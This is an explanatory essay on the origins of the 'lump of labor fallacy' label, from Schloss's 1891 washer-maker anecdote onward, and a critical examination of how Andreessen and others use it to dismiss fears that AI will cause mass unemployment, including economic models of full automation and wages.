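# The "lump of labor fallacy" argument against fears of AI job loss

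## What is the lump of labor fallacy, and where did the term come from?

The lump of labor fallacy is the mistaken belief that the total amount of work in an economy is fixed. If it were, any work done by a machine would be lost to people, and any newcomer who found a job would have taken it from somebody else. For more than a century, economists have used the term against trade unions, campaigners for a shorter working week and opponents of immigration. Some economists and technology investors now use it to answer the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass unemployment. Critics reply that this fear does not depend on believing that the amount of work is fixed.

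Suppose a town buys 200 loaves a day from two bakers, who bake 100 each, and new ovens let each of them bake 200. The fallacy is to conclude that one baker will have no work, which assumes that the town will buy 200 loaves whatever the price and won't spend the money it saves on anything else. But cheaper baking lowers the price of bread, and people buy more when it costs less. If they buy 400 loaves, both bakers are fully employed again. If they buy 300, there is only enough baking for one and a half jobs, and the other half has to come from whatever else people buy with their savings.

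Economists discuss such cases in terms of labor demand, the amount of human work that employers want to buy at a given wage. A new machine lowers labor demand where it is a substitute, doing a task in place of a person, and raises it where it is a complement, making human work at other tasks more valuable. The oven replaces some of the baker's hours, but it also gives the delivery driver more bread to carry. Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, argued in *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025) that people who feared machines in the past repeatedly saw the substitution but missed the complementing effect, which is much harder to spot.

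### Schloss and the washer-maker

The name comes from David F. Schloss, a British investigator of wages and working conditions. In 1891 he published "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece-Work" in the *Economic Review*, and he later reprinted it in his book *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*. Pieceworkers are paid for each item they make rather than for their hours. The book gives plenty of good reasons for disliking this. Employers cut the rate per piece once men had learned to work faster, they used the fastest workers to set the pace for the rest, and hurried work was often bad.

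Schloss thought one reason was plainly mistaken. A visitor to a dockyard asked a workman how many washers, the small metal rings that sit under a bolt, he made in a day. The man answered that he made about twice as many as when he was paid by the day. "I know I am doing wrong," he said. "I am taking away the work of another man." He added that he had permission from "the Society", meaning his union. He had apparently mistaken the visitor for a union investigator, so the apology may have been partly for show.

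Schloss attributed this to what he named "the theory of the Lump of Labour", which held that there is a fixed amount of work to do and that each man should avoid doing too much of it, so that the lump may be "spread out thin over the whole body of workpeople". He had stronger evidence for this than the washer-maker's case. The Bradford lodge of the Labourers' Union had a rule against doing double the required work, on the ground that doing so kept good members unemployed all year. A stevedore told the Labour Commission, an official inquiry, that dockers who doubled their wages at piecework ought to share the work with the men standing outside.

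Schloss attributed the policy partly to self-interest, as well as to confusion and solidarity. Unemployed members drew on union funds, and desperate men undercut the going wage, so a union had reason to keep the number of unemployed down. That part of the policy is a bargaining strategy, and it can benefit a single trade whether or not the amount of work in the whole economy is fixed.

In a short refutation, Schloss wrote that the theory rests on the "utterly untenable supposition" that the same work will get done however efficient the workers are. He compared refusing to do one's best to refusing to use good tools, and argued that nobody would create jobs by giving up steam ploughs for wooden ones and then scratching the ground with bare fingers. He said that a full treatment would take him too far afield, and he never explained how demand would grow. In a talk transcribed by the economics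 blog Angry Bear, Susskind credits him with the further argument that washers get cheaper, people buy more of them, and the man's workmates have more to do. A modern economist would answer the washer-maker that way, but this reasoning does not appear in Schloss's chapter.

Many later summaries are wrong to say that the term began as a retort to campaigners for shorter hours. Schloss wrote that the length of the working day was a separate question, and he thought a cut to eight hours highly desirable, provided that people worked well during them. The word "lump" also had a narrower sense at the time. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* notes that Henry Mayhew, the chronicler of London's poor, wrote in 1851 of "lump" labor on the docks, a form of subcontracting. Schloss quotes a cabinet-maker who complained of "lump-work", in which the employer fixed a price for a whole job after the man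 had started it.

### Older versions of the idea

Tom Walker, a Canadian trade unionist who writes on Angry Bear as "Sandwichman", has traced the idea back well before Schloss. The earliest statement he found, which he reprints in *'A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed'*, is in a 1780 pamphlet attributed to Dorning Rasbotham, a Lancashire magistrate, and written after riots against spinning machines. Rasbotham said the rioters believed there was a certain quantity of labor to perform, so if machines did a quarter of it, a quarter of the workers must lose their jobs or take lower wages. He called this principle false, writing that "a cheap market will always be full of customers." His explanation, which Schloss would leave out, was that cheaper and better goods open new markets, and supplying those markets takes more labor.

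In 1827 the economist John Ramsay M'Culloch judged that events had proved Rasbotham right, since employment in cotton had risen from under 30,000 in 1767 to nearly a million fifty years later. But growth in one trade is weak evidence for a rule about every machine. Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish church leader and economist, had already defended a version of the view that Rasbotham attacked. In the *Edinburgh Review* of May 1820, Chalmers wrote that there is a certain quantity of work to be done, which "does not admit of being much extended" merely because labor gets cheaper. This is a claim about elasticity, meaning how much demand grows when a price falls, and it is not a fallacy. It can hold for some products and not others.

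The link with working hours dates from the 1830s. Walter Van Trier, a Belgian economist whose account of Walker's research appears in Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID*, quotes a pamphlet on the Ten-Hour Bill, which proposed limiting the working day in factories. The pamphlet came out at the same time as E. C. Tufnell's book on trade unions, which drew on an 1833 Royal Commission report. According to the pamphlet, the unions calculated that if every mill ran one-sixth less time, owners would build one-sixth more mills and hire the unemployed to run them.

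### How the label spread

By 1904 Schloss's phrase was being used in this older dispute. In a history of the Lancashire cotton industry, the economist S. J. Chapman complained that early campaigners for shorter hours had often spoiled a sound case by appealing to the "lump of labour" fallacy, though he added that they also had good reasons, such as the health of the mill hands. Walker quotes the passage in *The Hours of Labour and the Problem of Social Cost*.

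Writers also applied the term to arguments about automation and early retirement. In his 2003 *New York Times* column "Lumps of Labor", Paul Krugman said a famous example of the fallacy was the 1950s warnings that automation would cause mass unemployment, and he put France's shorter working week in the same class. In early 2010 Bruce Bartlett used the label in *Forbes* to dismiss early retirement and work-sharing (shorter hours for each person, so that more people have jobs) as ways to raise employment. Both columns appear in Walker's *Facts or Fallacies?*, a series of posts on the term. In February 2024 Krugman used it against opponents of immigration. In May 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen also uses the term, applied it to fears about AI in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*.

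### Walker's objection

In *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, Walker (2007) argued that the authenticity of the fallacy charge is doubtful, that economists explain the error in contradictory ways, and that the charge has done harm by displacing a serious theory of working hours.

His usual test is to ask for evidence that the accused person believes in a fixed amount of work. When he asked Dean Baker, an American economist who had proposed subsidies for work-sharing, whether he believed this, Baker said no. Baker reasoned that a recession leaves too little demand for labor, and that it is then better for more people to work fewer hours each. Krugman came close to the same position in November 2009. He still preferred a large government stimulus, but Congress would not pay for one, so he called work-sharing worth considering.

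Walker is half right about the contradictions. His earlier chapter, *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* (2000), compares three dictionaries of economics. According to one, people who believe the fallacy forget that labor demand depends on wages. According to another, they underrate what governments can do to stimulate an economy, and according to the third, they overlook new wants and new industries. These explanations are compatible, since a belief can be wrong for several reasons. Walker does better with two academic treatments of work-sharing. Jennifer Hunt argued that limits on hours make labor less attractive to employers, who then use less of it. Richard Layard and colleagues allowed that shorter hours might reduce unemployment at first, but argued that this would cause inflation, which a government would have to tolerate or bring down by letting unemployment rise again.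 Either argument might be a good objection to the policy, but neither shows that advocates of work-sharing think the amount of work is fixed.

Walker wants to revive Chapman's 1909 theory of working hours. Tired people produce less, so beyond a certain length of day, an extra hour raises today's output but lowers tomorrow's. Competition stops firms from settling on the best length. In Walker's example, a worker makes eight units in a ten-hour day but could make nine in an eight-hour day once rested. If an employer cuts the day to eight hours but still pays $100 a day, output drops at once to 6.4 units, then takes four months to climb to nine. The employer loses money for about the first two and a half months, a total of $557 per worker. A rival who has spent nothing can then hire the rested workers away with a slightly higher wage. Each firm therefore has reason not to shorten the day, and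 a legal limit on hours could leave both employers and workers better off. John Hicks, later a Nobel laureate, called Chapman's account the classical statement of the theory of hours in a free market.

It is less certain that shorter hours would also create jobs. Using estimates from 1962 of how output varies with hours, Walker calculates that a cut from 42 hours a week to 37.8 would raise output per hour by 4.9 percent and lower output per worker by 5.6 percent. Employers would then need 5.9 percent more full-time work to produce as much as before. The 5.9 percent is not a forecast, because it assumes that total output stays constant, which is close to what the economist Lawrence Katz accuses advocates of work-sharing of assuming. Walker himself does not assume a fixed amount of work, since he also expects lower costs per unit to raise sales.

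Mainstream economists are accused of putting words in people's mouths, but they reply that people can reason as if the amount of work were fixed without saying so. Tito Boeri and colleagues call fixed work a "popular idea" that economists fight against, in a 2017 paper quoted in Angry Bear's *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018). Van Trier describes the assumption as "at least implicit" in his account of the economists' charge on Angry Bear. On that reading, anyone who concludes from "a machine does this job now" that "there is one job fewer" has relied on the premise, whether or not they would endorse it.

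Some evidence supports the reply. The Bradford rule and the stevedore's testimony fit it, and Chapman found the error in the short-hours movement's propaganda even though he sympathized with the movement. Walker himself concedes, in a comment under *Facts or Fallacies Part III*, that people sometimes commit the fallacy, though he thinks this is rare. The claim that older people who stay in work keep young people out assumes a fixed number of jobs if it means that every one of them does, but not if it means that some do.

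People may also reason this way because it is often nearly right on a small scale. A ship holds only so much cargo, so a docker who unloads twice as much of it leaves less for other dockers that day. Robert Hoxie, an American labor economist, granted in 1917 that economists were right about society as a whole and in the long run. Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory"* (2017) reprints the passage in which he objected that workers do not live in society as a whole. Philip Wicksteed, who opposed lump-of-labor economics, had described the incentive in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), writing that each group of workers gains if society is rich in everything except what that group supplies.

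### Total work and human work

Walker and his opponents agree that the amount of work is not fixed, but disagree about whether people believe it is. Their agreement does not settle whether machines can reduce the need for workers. Rasbotham answered the rioters by arguing that cheaper goods bring more customers. More customers for washers lead to more washers being made, but this requires more washer-makers only if the extra washers still need human labor. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the generation after Rasbotham, had already accepted that machinery could put some laborers out of work.

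In his talk, Susskind accepts that technology increases the total amount of work but denies that people must be best placed to do the additional work. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) also argues that the complementing effect of machines could weaken as they take over more tasks. The total amount of work could then keep growing while employers' demand for human labor shrank.

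## How is the fallacy used to answer fears about AI and jobs?

Marc Andreessen thinks new demand will keep people in work however good machines get. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, he called the lump of labor fallacy the core mistake of people who expect automation to destroy jobs (Andreessen, 2023).

### From cheaper goods to new jobs

Andreessen argues that technology raises productivity, so firms get more output from fewer inputs and their prices fall. Customers who pay less for the things they already buy then have money to spend on others. This extra demand leads businesses to produce more and to develop new products and industries, which he concludes will create jobs for the people whom machines replaced.

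Suppose a good takes one hour to make, the wage is $20 an hour, and labor is the only cost, so the good sells for $20. Buyers take 100 units, and the $2,000 they spend pays for 100 hours of work. Then productivity doubles, the price falls to $10, and buyers take 150 units, which need 75 hours of work. They now spend $1,500 on the good and have $500 left to spend on other things, which pays for another 25 hours of work at $20 an hour. Total hours stay at 100. Someone who assumed that buyers would still take only 100 units and would not spend their savings would have predicted a loss of 50 hours.

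The result holds only if total spending stays at $2,000 and the $500 buys things made by people. If buyers don't spend the $500, total hours drop to 75. Dean Baker had this kind of shortfall in mind when he defended work-sharing in a recession. If buyers spend the $500 but only half of it pays for human work, they add 12.5 hours, for a total of 87.5.

Competition also has to push the price down. A firm that could keep charging $20 would sell 100 units, pay for 50 hours and keep an extra $1,000. Employment would then depend on what its owners did with the money. Andreessen replies that owners make the most profit by selling to the largest possible market, so AI companies will undercut each other if they have to operate in a free market. He has also cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. David George,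 a partner at Andreessen's firm, adds in a16z's 2026 essay that even if AI made a few people extremely rich, they would have to spend their money somewhere, which would create new service industries. His argument depends on the second assumption, that the things they buy take human work to provide.

Andreessen promises more jobs, but employment in the example does not grow. The number of hours worked equals spending on human work divided by the hourly wage, so with $2,000 of spending and a $20 wage it is 100, whatever people buy. People are richer, because they now have 150 units plus whatever the other 25 hours produced. But employment grows only if spending on human work rises faster than wages.

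### Jobs in the same industry

Andreessen also says that technology generally increases the number of jobs in the industry that adopts it. This does not follow from rejecting the fallacy, and it is wrong as a general rule. In the example, productivity doubles but sales rise by only half, so the industry loses a quarter of its hours. Sales would have to double to keep hours where they were. Farming is a well-known counterexample, since its share of American employment fell from about a third to about 2 percent while farm output almost tripled.

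Those farming figures come from George's essay, which makes a more careful claim. George accepts that technology roughly halved travel agency payrolls after 2000, but argues that the agents found work elsewhere. He concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods is limited, because few households want a third car. He therefore defends only the claim about the whole economy, which is the one that matters for mass unemployment. The new work may still go to different people in a different town. Robert Hoxie's point that workers do not live in society as a whole applies to those who lost the old work.

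Alan Jacobs, a literary critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, thought this part was sometimes effective. But he objected that technology obviously does destroy jobs, and that Andreessen can only mean that it makes other jobs possible. Jacobs asked what happens if the new jobs are less satisfying or meaningful than the ones they replace. Andreessen's chain of reasoning doesn't address that question because it covers only hours and dollars.

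### Higher wages

Andreessen argues separately that wages will rise. In standard theory, competition sets the wage at the marginal product of labor, the extra output from adding one more worker or hour. He reasons that a worker with better technology is more productive, so either the employer or a rival will pay the worker more.

He is right about machines that complement workers. If a drone lets a surveyor cover three sites a day instead of one, each surveyor a firm hires brings in three sites' worth of fees, and firms will bid against each other for surveyors. But output per worker is an average, and it can rise without any rise in the marginal product, which is the output added by hiring one more worker.

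Suppose ten people in a warehouse pack 1,000 parcels a day by hand, and an eleventh would add 100. The owner installs a machine that packs 2,000 parcels a day with two attendants. Output per worker rises from 100 parcels to 1,000. But a third worker would have nothing to do at the machine and could only pack another 100 by hand. If the price of packing a parcel has halved, that work is worth half as much as before. The owner has no reason to pay the attendants ten times the old wage when eight former packers would gladly take their jobs.

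Across the economy, average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. If output per worker rises from $100 to $150 while the labor share falls from 60 percent to 40 percent, average pay stays at $60. Productivity growth therefore raises pay only if the labor share doesn't fall enough to cancel it, and Andreessen gives no reason why the labor share couldn't fall that much.

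The claim that wages will rise also relies on the same productivity gain as the claim that prices will fall. In the $20 example, the price fell to $10 because the wage stayed at $20 an hour. If the wage had doubled to $40, the good would still have cost $20, and buyers would have had no savings to spend elsewhere. A firm can divide the gain, for instance by paying $30 an hour and charging $15, but it can't give all of it to both workers and customers. Even if the wage stays at $20, workers gain from the lower price, since an hour's pay buys two units instead of one.

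George cites pay data from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the overall average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. This fits the idea that technology made the remaining agents more valuable, but average earnings would also rise if the worst-paid agents were the ones who left.

### Endless wants

The chain would break if people ran out of things to buy. Andreessen rules this out with a line he credits to the economist Milton Friedman: "Human wants and needs are endless." Elsewhere he says Friedman called wants "infinite". An undated page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) has a longer version, which concludes that there will always be new industries and professions. Neither Andreessen nor the IEET page gives a source. Friedman may well have said something similar, but the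 attribution is unverified.

The chain works as long as people find something worth buying with the $500, as they usually have. Their wants do not have to be endless. George points to John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people found new things to do with much of the time Keynes expected them to take off.

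In another 2023 essay, Andreessen draws a much stronger conclusion: because wants are infinite, economic demand is infinite, and job growth can continue forever. This argument has two gaps. A want becomes demand only when somebody can pay, and a person who has lost a job wants as much as before but buys less. Demand then creates a job only if a business needs a person to meet it. George also overlooks the second gap when he writes that fears of a job apocalypse depend on assuming that human wants and ideas suddenly freeze, since Susskind doubts the future of human work without assuming this.

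Andreessen says these ideas are in standard economics textbooks, but neither of the works he recommends is a textbook. The first is "The Curse of Machinery", a chapter in *Economics in One Lesson*, a popular book by the journalist Henry Hazlitt. The second is a satire by the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, in which candlemakers petition the government to block out the sun because it competes unfairly with them. Bastiat makes a good argument against keeping things scarce to protect the people who make them, since customers gain from free light. But this doesn't show that the candlemakers would find other work at similar pay, which is what worries people about AI.

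### Other versions of the argument

Andreessen was using the label nine years before his AI essay. In a series of Twitter posts, Andreessen (2014) called the thesis that "robots eat all the jobs" Luddism and a lump of labor fallacy. He thought the best book for the thesis was *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. But he also said that for the thesis to be right, either people would have to have no new wants, or most people would have to be unable to adapt to the new fields of work. The second case is frictional technological unemployment, in which there is enough work, but displaced people cannot take it because of skills, place or identity.

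He took that possibility seriously enough to recommend better access to education, markets that let capital and labor move quickly, and a "vigorous social safety net". His recommendations did not cover the case in which machines also do the work in the new fields. In the same posts, he imagined a world where machines supply housing, food and health care for free and nobody works in those fields. He wrote that people would turn to culture, science, exploration and new forms of status seeking, but he did not explain who would pay them.

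In a June 2014 column for the *Financial Times*, Andreessen defined the fallacy more narrowly than usual. *Supply Creates Its Own Demon* (EconoSpeak, 2014) quotes the opening, which describes a fixed amount of work to be done "by humans". Andreessen answered that wants are infinite, so there is always more to do. This disproves the idea that total work is fixed, but it does not show that there will be more work for humans, which is what his definition is about.

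In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (March 2023), Andreessen set aside what he called the standard arguments, including Hazlitt's and Bastiat's, promising to return to them. He argued instead that AI could not raise overall unemployment, even if the Luddites were right, because it was "already illegal for most of the economy". By this he meant that regulation, occupational licensing and cartels keep new technology from lowering prices in education, health care and housing. Prices there rise while those of televisions and software fall, so the regulated sectors make up a growing share of the economy, which he expected to approach 99 percent.

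His March argument, that jobs were safe because AI could not spread through most of the economy, does not depend on whether the amount of work is fixed, and it holds only while the barriers remain. It also fits badly with his June essay, in which he predicted that AI would create a boom in jobs and wages if it was allowed to spread.

The March argument gives one reason to expect the $500 in the example to reach human workers, since schools and hospitals employ a lot of people. But if prices there are soaring, as Andreessen says, some of the $500 will go to higher prices instead of more hours of work.

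Andreessen returned to the standard arguments in June and again in October. The October essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), is sometimes cited as a source for his use of the lump of labor fallacy, but the phrase does not appear in it. He bases his argument there on infinite wants, wages that follow marginal productivity, and comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does the task better. He claims that in a properly free market, comparative advantage guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology". This claim is stronger than the price chain supports and needs a separate defense.

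George brought the label back in May 2026, calling fears of a permanent underclass the same fallacy "with updated branding". He concedes more than Andreessen did in 2023. He expects AI to eliminate some jobs and shrink others, with painful transitions, and he supports retraining. But he says that for every job at risk of being replaced, there are others that AI will make more valuable. Part of his evidence is that executives on earnings calls mention AI as an aid to workers about eight times as often as a replacement for them. Executives have obvious reasons to prefer the first description, so this is weak evidence about what they will do.

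His main addition is the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. George argues that as AI makes thinking cheaper, the economy will use far more of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a similar case that week. Slok relies more on the Jevons paradox, with Microsoft Excel as his example, than on the lump of labor label. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also mentioned the paradox that week while announcing new tools for Wall Street. As Lichtenberg notes, a16z has a financial interest in the argument because it has invested billions in AI companies that could suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer, though this does not make the argument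 wrong.

The Jevons paradox is about demand for the input that gets cheaper. Britain burned more coal because engines used it more efficiently, and by the same logic cheaper machine thinking should lead to much more of it. That would mean more human work only if people are still needed alongside the machines. Slok says that Excel made financial analysis affordable to many more businesses without reducing the need for accountants, but somebody still has to decide what goes into a spreadsheet.

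## Does the argument still work if AI can do all human work?

Andreessen's argument depends on people doing at least some of the new work. That no longer follows under full substitution, where AI and robots can do every paid task, old or new, at least as well as people. Total work could then grow without limit while demand for human work fell.

In the earlier $20 example, a lower price saved buyers $500, which paid for 25 hours of human work elsewhere. If AI can do that work for less than $20 an hour, buyers won't spend the $500 on human work at that wage. Total spending is still $2,000, and buyers may want new things, but employment falls from 100 hours to 75. It falls to zero if AI also takes over making the original good.

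David Ricardo argued in 1821 that machinery could harm workers, and he did not assume a fixed amount of work. In a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he described an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages. One year, half the workers build a machine, so the business produces only half the usual food and other necessities. After taking his usual profit, the employer has £5,500 left for the next year's wages. Ricardo expected savings from higher profits to bring back some of the lost jobs. If AI can do all human work, those savings could go into more machines that need no workers.

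Andreessen considered this case in his June 2023 essay. He argued that if machines replaced all existing human labor, prices would fall almost to zero and demand would explode. Entrepreneurs would create new industries and hire as many people and as much AI as they could. If AI then took over the new work too, the cycle would repeat. This argument explains why firms would want to produce more, but not why they would hire people to do it. A firm that can get an hour's worth of human work from AI for $5 has no reason to pay a person $20, and that would be true in every round of the cycle.

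Susskind calls the possible result structural technological unemployment, meaning that there is too little demand for human work to employ everyone. He thinks it is not inevitable and would come gradually. Many economic models of full substitution contain no unemployment because wages fall until everyone who wants a job has one, so the harm is low pay instead. But if AI reduced the value of someone's work to $10 an hour, a $15 minimum wage would leave that person unemployed.

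### Comparative advantage

Andreessen gives a better reply in the *Manifesto*, based on comparative advantage. Noah Smith (2024), an economics blogger, makes this argument more fully in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He imagines a venture capitalist called "Marc" who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because each hour Marc spent typing would be an hour he couldn't spend making deals.

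Suppose one hour of AI time can do the legal work that takes a person 10 hours, or the data entry that takes a person 1,000. AI is better at both, but doing one human hour's worth of legal work takes a tenth of an hour of AI time, which could have done 100 human hours of data entry. A person who does the same legal work gives up only one hour of data entry. People therefore have a comparative advantage in legal work and should do that job.

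The job's pay depends on the price of AI. If clients can rent as many AI-hours as they like at $100 each, nobody will pay a human lawyer more than $10 an hour, because $100 buys ten human hours' worth of legal work from an AI. The ceiling for data entry is 10 cents an hour. If the price of an AI-hour drops to $1, the ceiling on legal pay drops to 10 cents an hour, even though people's comparative advantage in law hasn't changed.

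Comparative advantage also doesn't require AI to leave the legal work to people. Pascual Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist and adviser to Anthropic, notes in *We Won't be Missed* that in Ricardo's original example of two countries trading two goods, only one country has to specialize. The other, if it has enough resources, makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the same way, abundant AI would do all the data entry and much of the legal work, and human lawyers would work alongside it at the rate AI set.

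Smith answers that AI will be scarce because running it takes computing power, or compute, and the world will only ever have a limited amount. In his example, a given amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. As long as engineering can use all the compute, leaving the appointment to the human doctor produces more total value. Scarcity would also raise the ceiling on the lawyers' pay, to $500 if buyers bid the price of an AI-hour up to $5,000.

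Some of Smith's readers objected that compute will become extremely cheap. He replied that this wouldn't matter, however abundant compute became, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. The best uses may become more valuable, but the price of compute depends on the least valuable use that still attracts a buyer. If companies keep building data centers, there will eventually be enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, and the rest will go to the $1,000 appointments. The human doctor, who produces a fifth as much as the AI, can then charge at most a fifth of what the compute costs.

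When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs were possible, not certain. Those jobs depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too, and AI's owners could bid up its price until others could not afford food. Smith therefore favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land. His argument for human wages relies partly on regulation, whereas Andreessen claimed that a free market would be enough.

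In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains why economists disagree about the price of AI labor. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a combination of chips, software, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious human adults do. Economists have found that when a population grows, people find new productive things to do and their labor keeps its value. They have also found that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and it gets cheaper. AGI is both labor and a manufactured product, so the first finding implies that an hour of AI work should stay expensive however many hours are available, while the second implies that it should become cheap.

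The rule for labor is the usual answer to the lump of labor fallacy, applied to machines. If AIs never run out of valuable work, an AI-hour keeps its price and human pay has a high ceiling. Byrnes thinks people who rely on this rule tend to ignore the other rule, citing the debate over Maxwell Tabarrok's post *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The price of an AI-hour at any moment depends on whether new uses for AI appear faster than new chips and robots. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run at today's prices. A commenter on his post added that in an economy with 100 times more AIs than people, unemployment could be 1 percent even if every person were out of work.

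Limits on chip-making may slow the fall in AI prices. According to an Econlib article, shrinking transistors to the width of a carbon atom would increase their density by a factor of only about 140. But the article also notes that AI costs fell by a larger factor in the past two years. Most of that drop must have come from something other than density, so the density limit is a poor guide to future prices. Andreessen himself, in a passage of his *Manifesto* quoted by Fortune (2023), looks forward to AI and energy that are both "too cheap to meter". AI that cheap would leave the ceiling on human pay, in dollars, close to zero.

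### Wages and the labor share

Low pay in dollars need not make anyone poor if prices fall too. Suppose an AI-hour can also bake 50 loaves of bread, and bread has no other costs. If an AI-hour costs $100, a loaf costs $2, and a lawyer earning $10 an hour can buy five loaves with an hour's pay. If the price of an AI-hour falls to $1, a loaf falls to 2 cents and the lawyer's hourly pay to 10 cents, which still buys five loaves. Now suppose each loaf also takes $1 worth of land and energy, whatever AI costs. An hour's pay then buys 3.3 loaves when an AI-hour costs $100, but only about a tenth of a loaf when it costs $1.

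Restrepo's chapter covers the first of these cases, in which compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replicate any human task, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. An hour of human work is then worth the compute it saves. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, such as crafts and hospitality. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because the wages are lower than the cost of automating it. People could keep those jobs indefinitely, but their wages would never rise much.

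The labor share, meanwhile, falls toward zero. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute, the economy has another 100 units in its data centers, and each unit produces $1 of output. Workers get $100 out of $200, or half. If the data centers grow to 9,900 units, output rises to $10,000, wages are still $100, and the labor share is 1 percent. Nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut, but all the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

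Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive market, employers outside the zone would have to pay them at least the value of that output, since otherwise moving them into the zone would raise total output. The argument is about total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

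Restrepo concedes that the proof doesn't hold if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI's owners for land and energy. He expects AI to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he says, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources as well as their labor. That is true of people as a group, but a renter with no assets would get only the wages.

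Pay could also rise for years before it fell. While AI can do most of a job but not all of it, the remaining tasks limit production, so the people who do them become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, their pay drops suddenly if plenty of compute is already available when AI learns the last task, but the change is gradual if compute is scarce. Smith describes a similar result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the final task. Smith adds that wages in that model can rise without limit if a few tasks remain that only people can do.

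In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers the case in which land and other resources stay scarce. He uses a standard formula for output, *Y = A L^a K^b*, where *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. If AI can do all human work, adding AIs has the same effect on wages as adding workers. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, the missing 0.1 represents land, which is in fixed supply. If labor then grows 100-fold and capital doesn't grow, wages fall by 84 percent. If both grow 100-fold, wages fall by 37 percent, and technology has to improve by 58 percent to offset the fall.

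Barnett expects technology to improve enough to keep wages up for a while, perhaps many years. But it can't improve forever. Growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, extra AIs push wages down again. In an economy with only human workers, wages could not stay below what people need to buy food, because the workforce would shrink. With AI, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower.

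Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The physical limits on technology support his long-run conclusion, but they are much too far off to support the 20-year figure. That figure depends more on whether companies can build AIs faster than the factories and railways the AIs would use, and Barnett admits that AI might help build those faster too.

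He also answers the lump of labor charge directly. He accepts that people could find some kind of work after AGI, since anyone can get a job by accepting low enough pay, but he denies that comparative advantage ensures enough pay to live on. However, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation could make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also get income from sources such as investments. This assumes that people own investments or that somebody shares the proceeds with them.

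### Work that people want done by people

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them, however good the machines are. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could greatly increase labor's share of income. Suppose machine-made goods can give someone up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods can add at most one more. Once people have nearly all of the 10, doubling their machine-made goods adds almost nothing, while a concert by human musicians is worth as much as ever. Labor's share would then rise toward 100 percent, although people could live almost as well without human-made goods.

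Trammell doubts this will happen, because labor isn't the only thing that will stay scarce. People will also compete for land, natural beaches and military power. Human-made goods also take time to consume. Trammell expects many people who prefer a driverless taxi would not switch to one with a human driver even if the ride were free, and a concert by human musicians may have to compete with much better entertainment.

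Trammell also expects AI to keep inventing things that people want more. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, largely because companies kept introducing new drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. Trammell's conclusion is about the labor share, and he thinks wages may well rise while it falls.

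The economist Brian Albrecht is more optimistic. In *You are not a horse* (2026), he agrees that firms would use only AI if it were a perfect substitute for human labor and at all cheaper, but he doubts that it will become a perfect substitute. He points out that demand for human labor would reach zero only if no product that anyone buys involved a person at any stage of its supply chain. If AI took over 85 percent of spending and labor made up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest, the labor share would still be at least 4.5 percent.

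Albrecht calls this a lower bound, but it is only as reliable as the two percentages he chose. If the labor share fell this far from the 60 percent in the earlier example, output would have to grow more than 13-fold just to keep total pay the same. That could happen, and Albrecht is right that labor demand can rise while the labor share falls.

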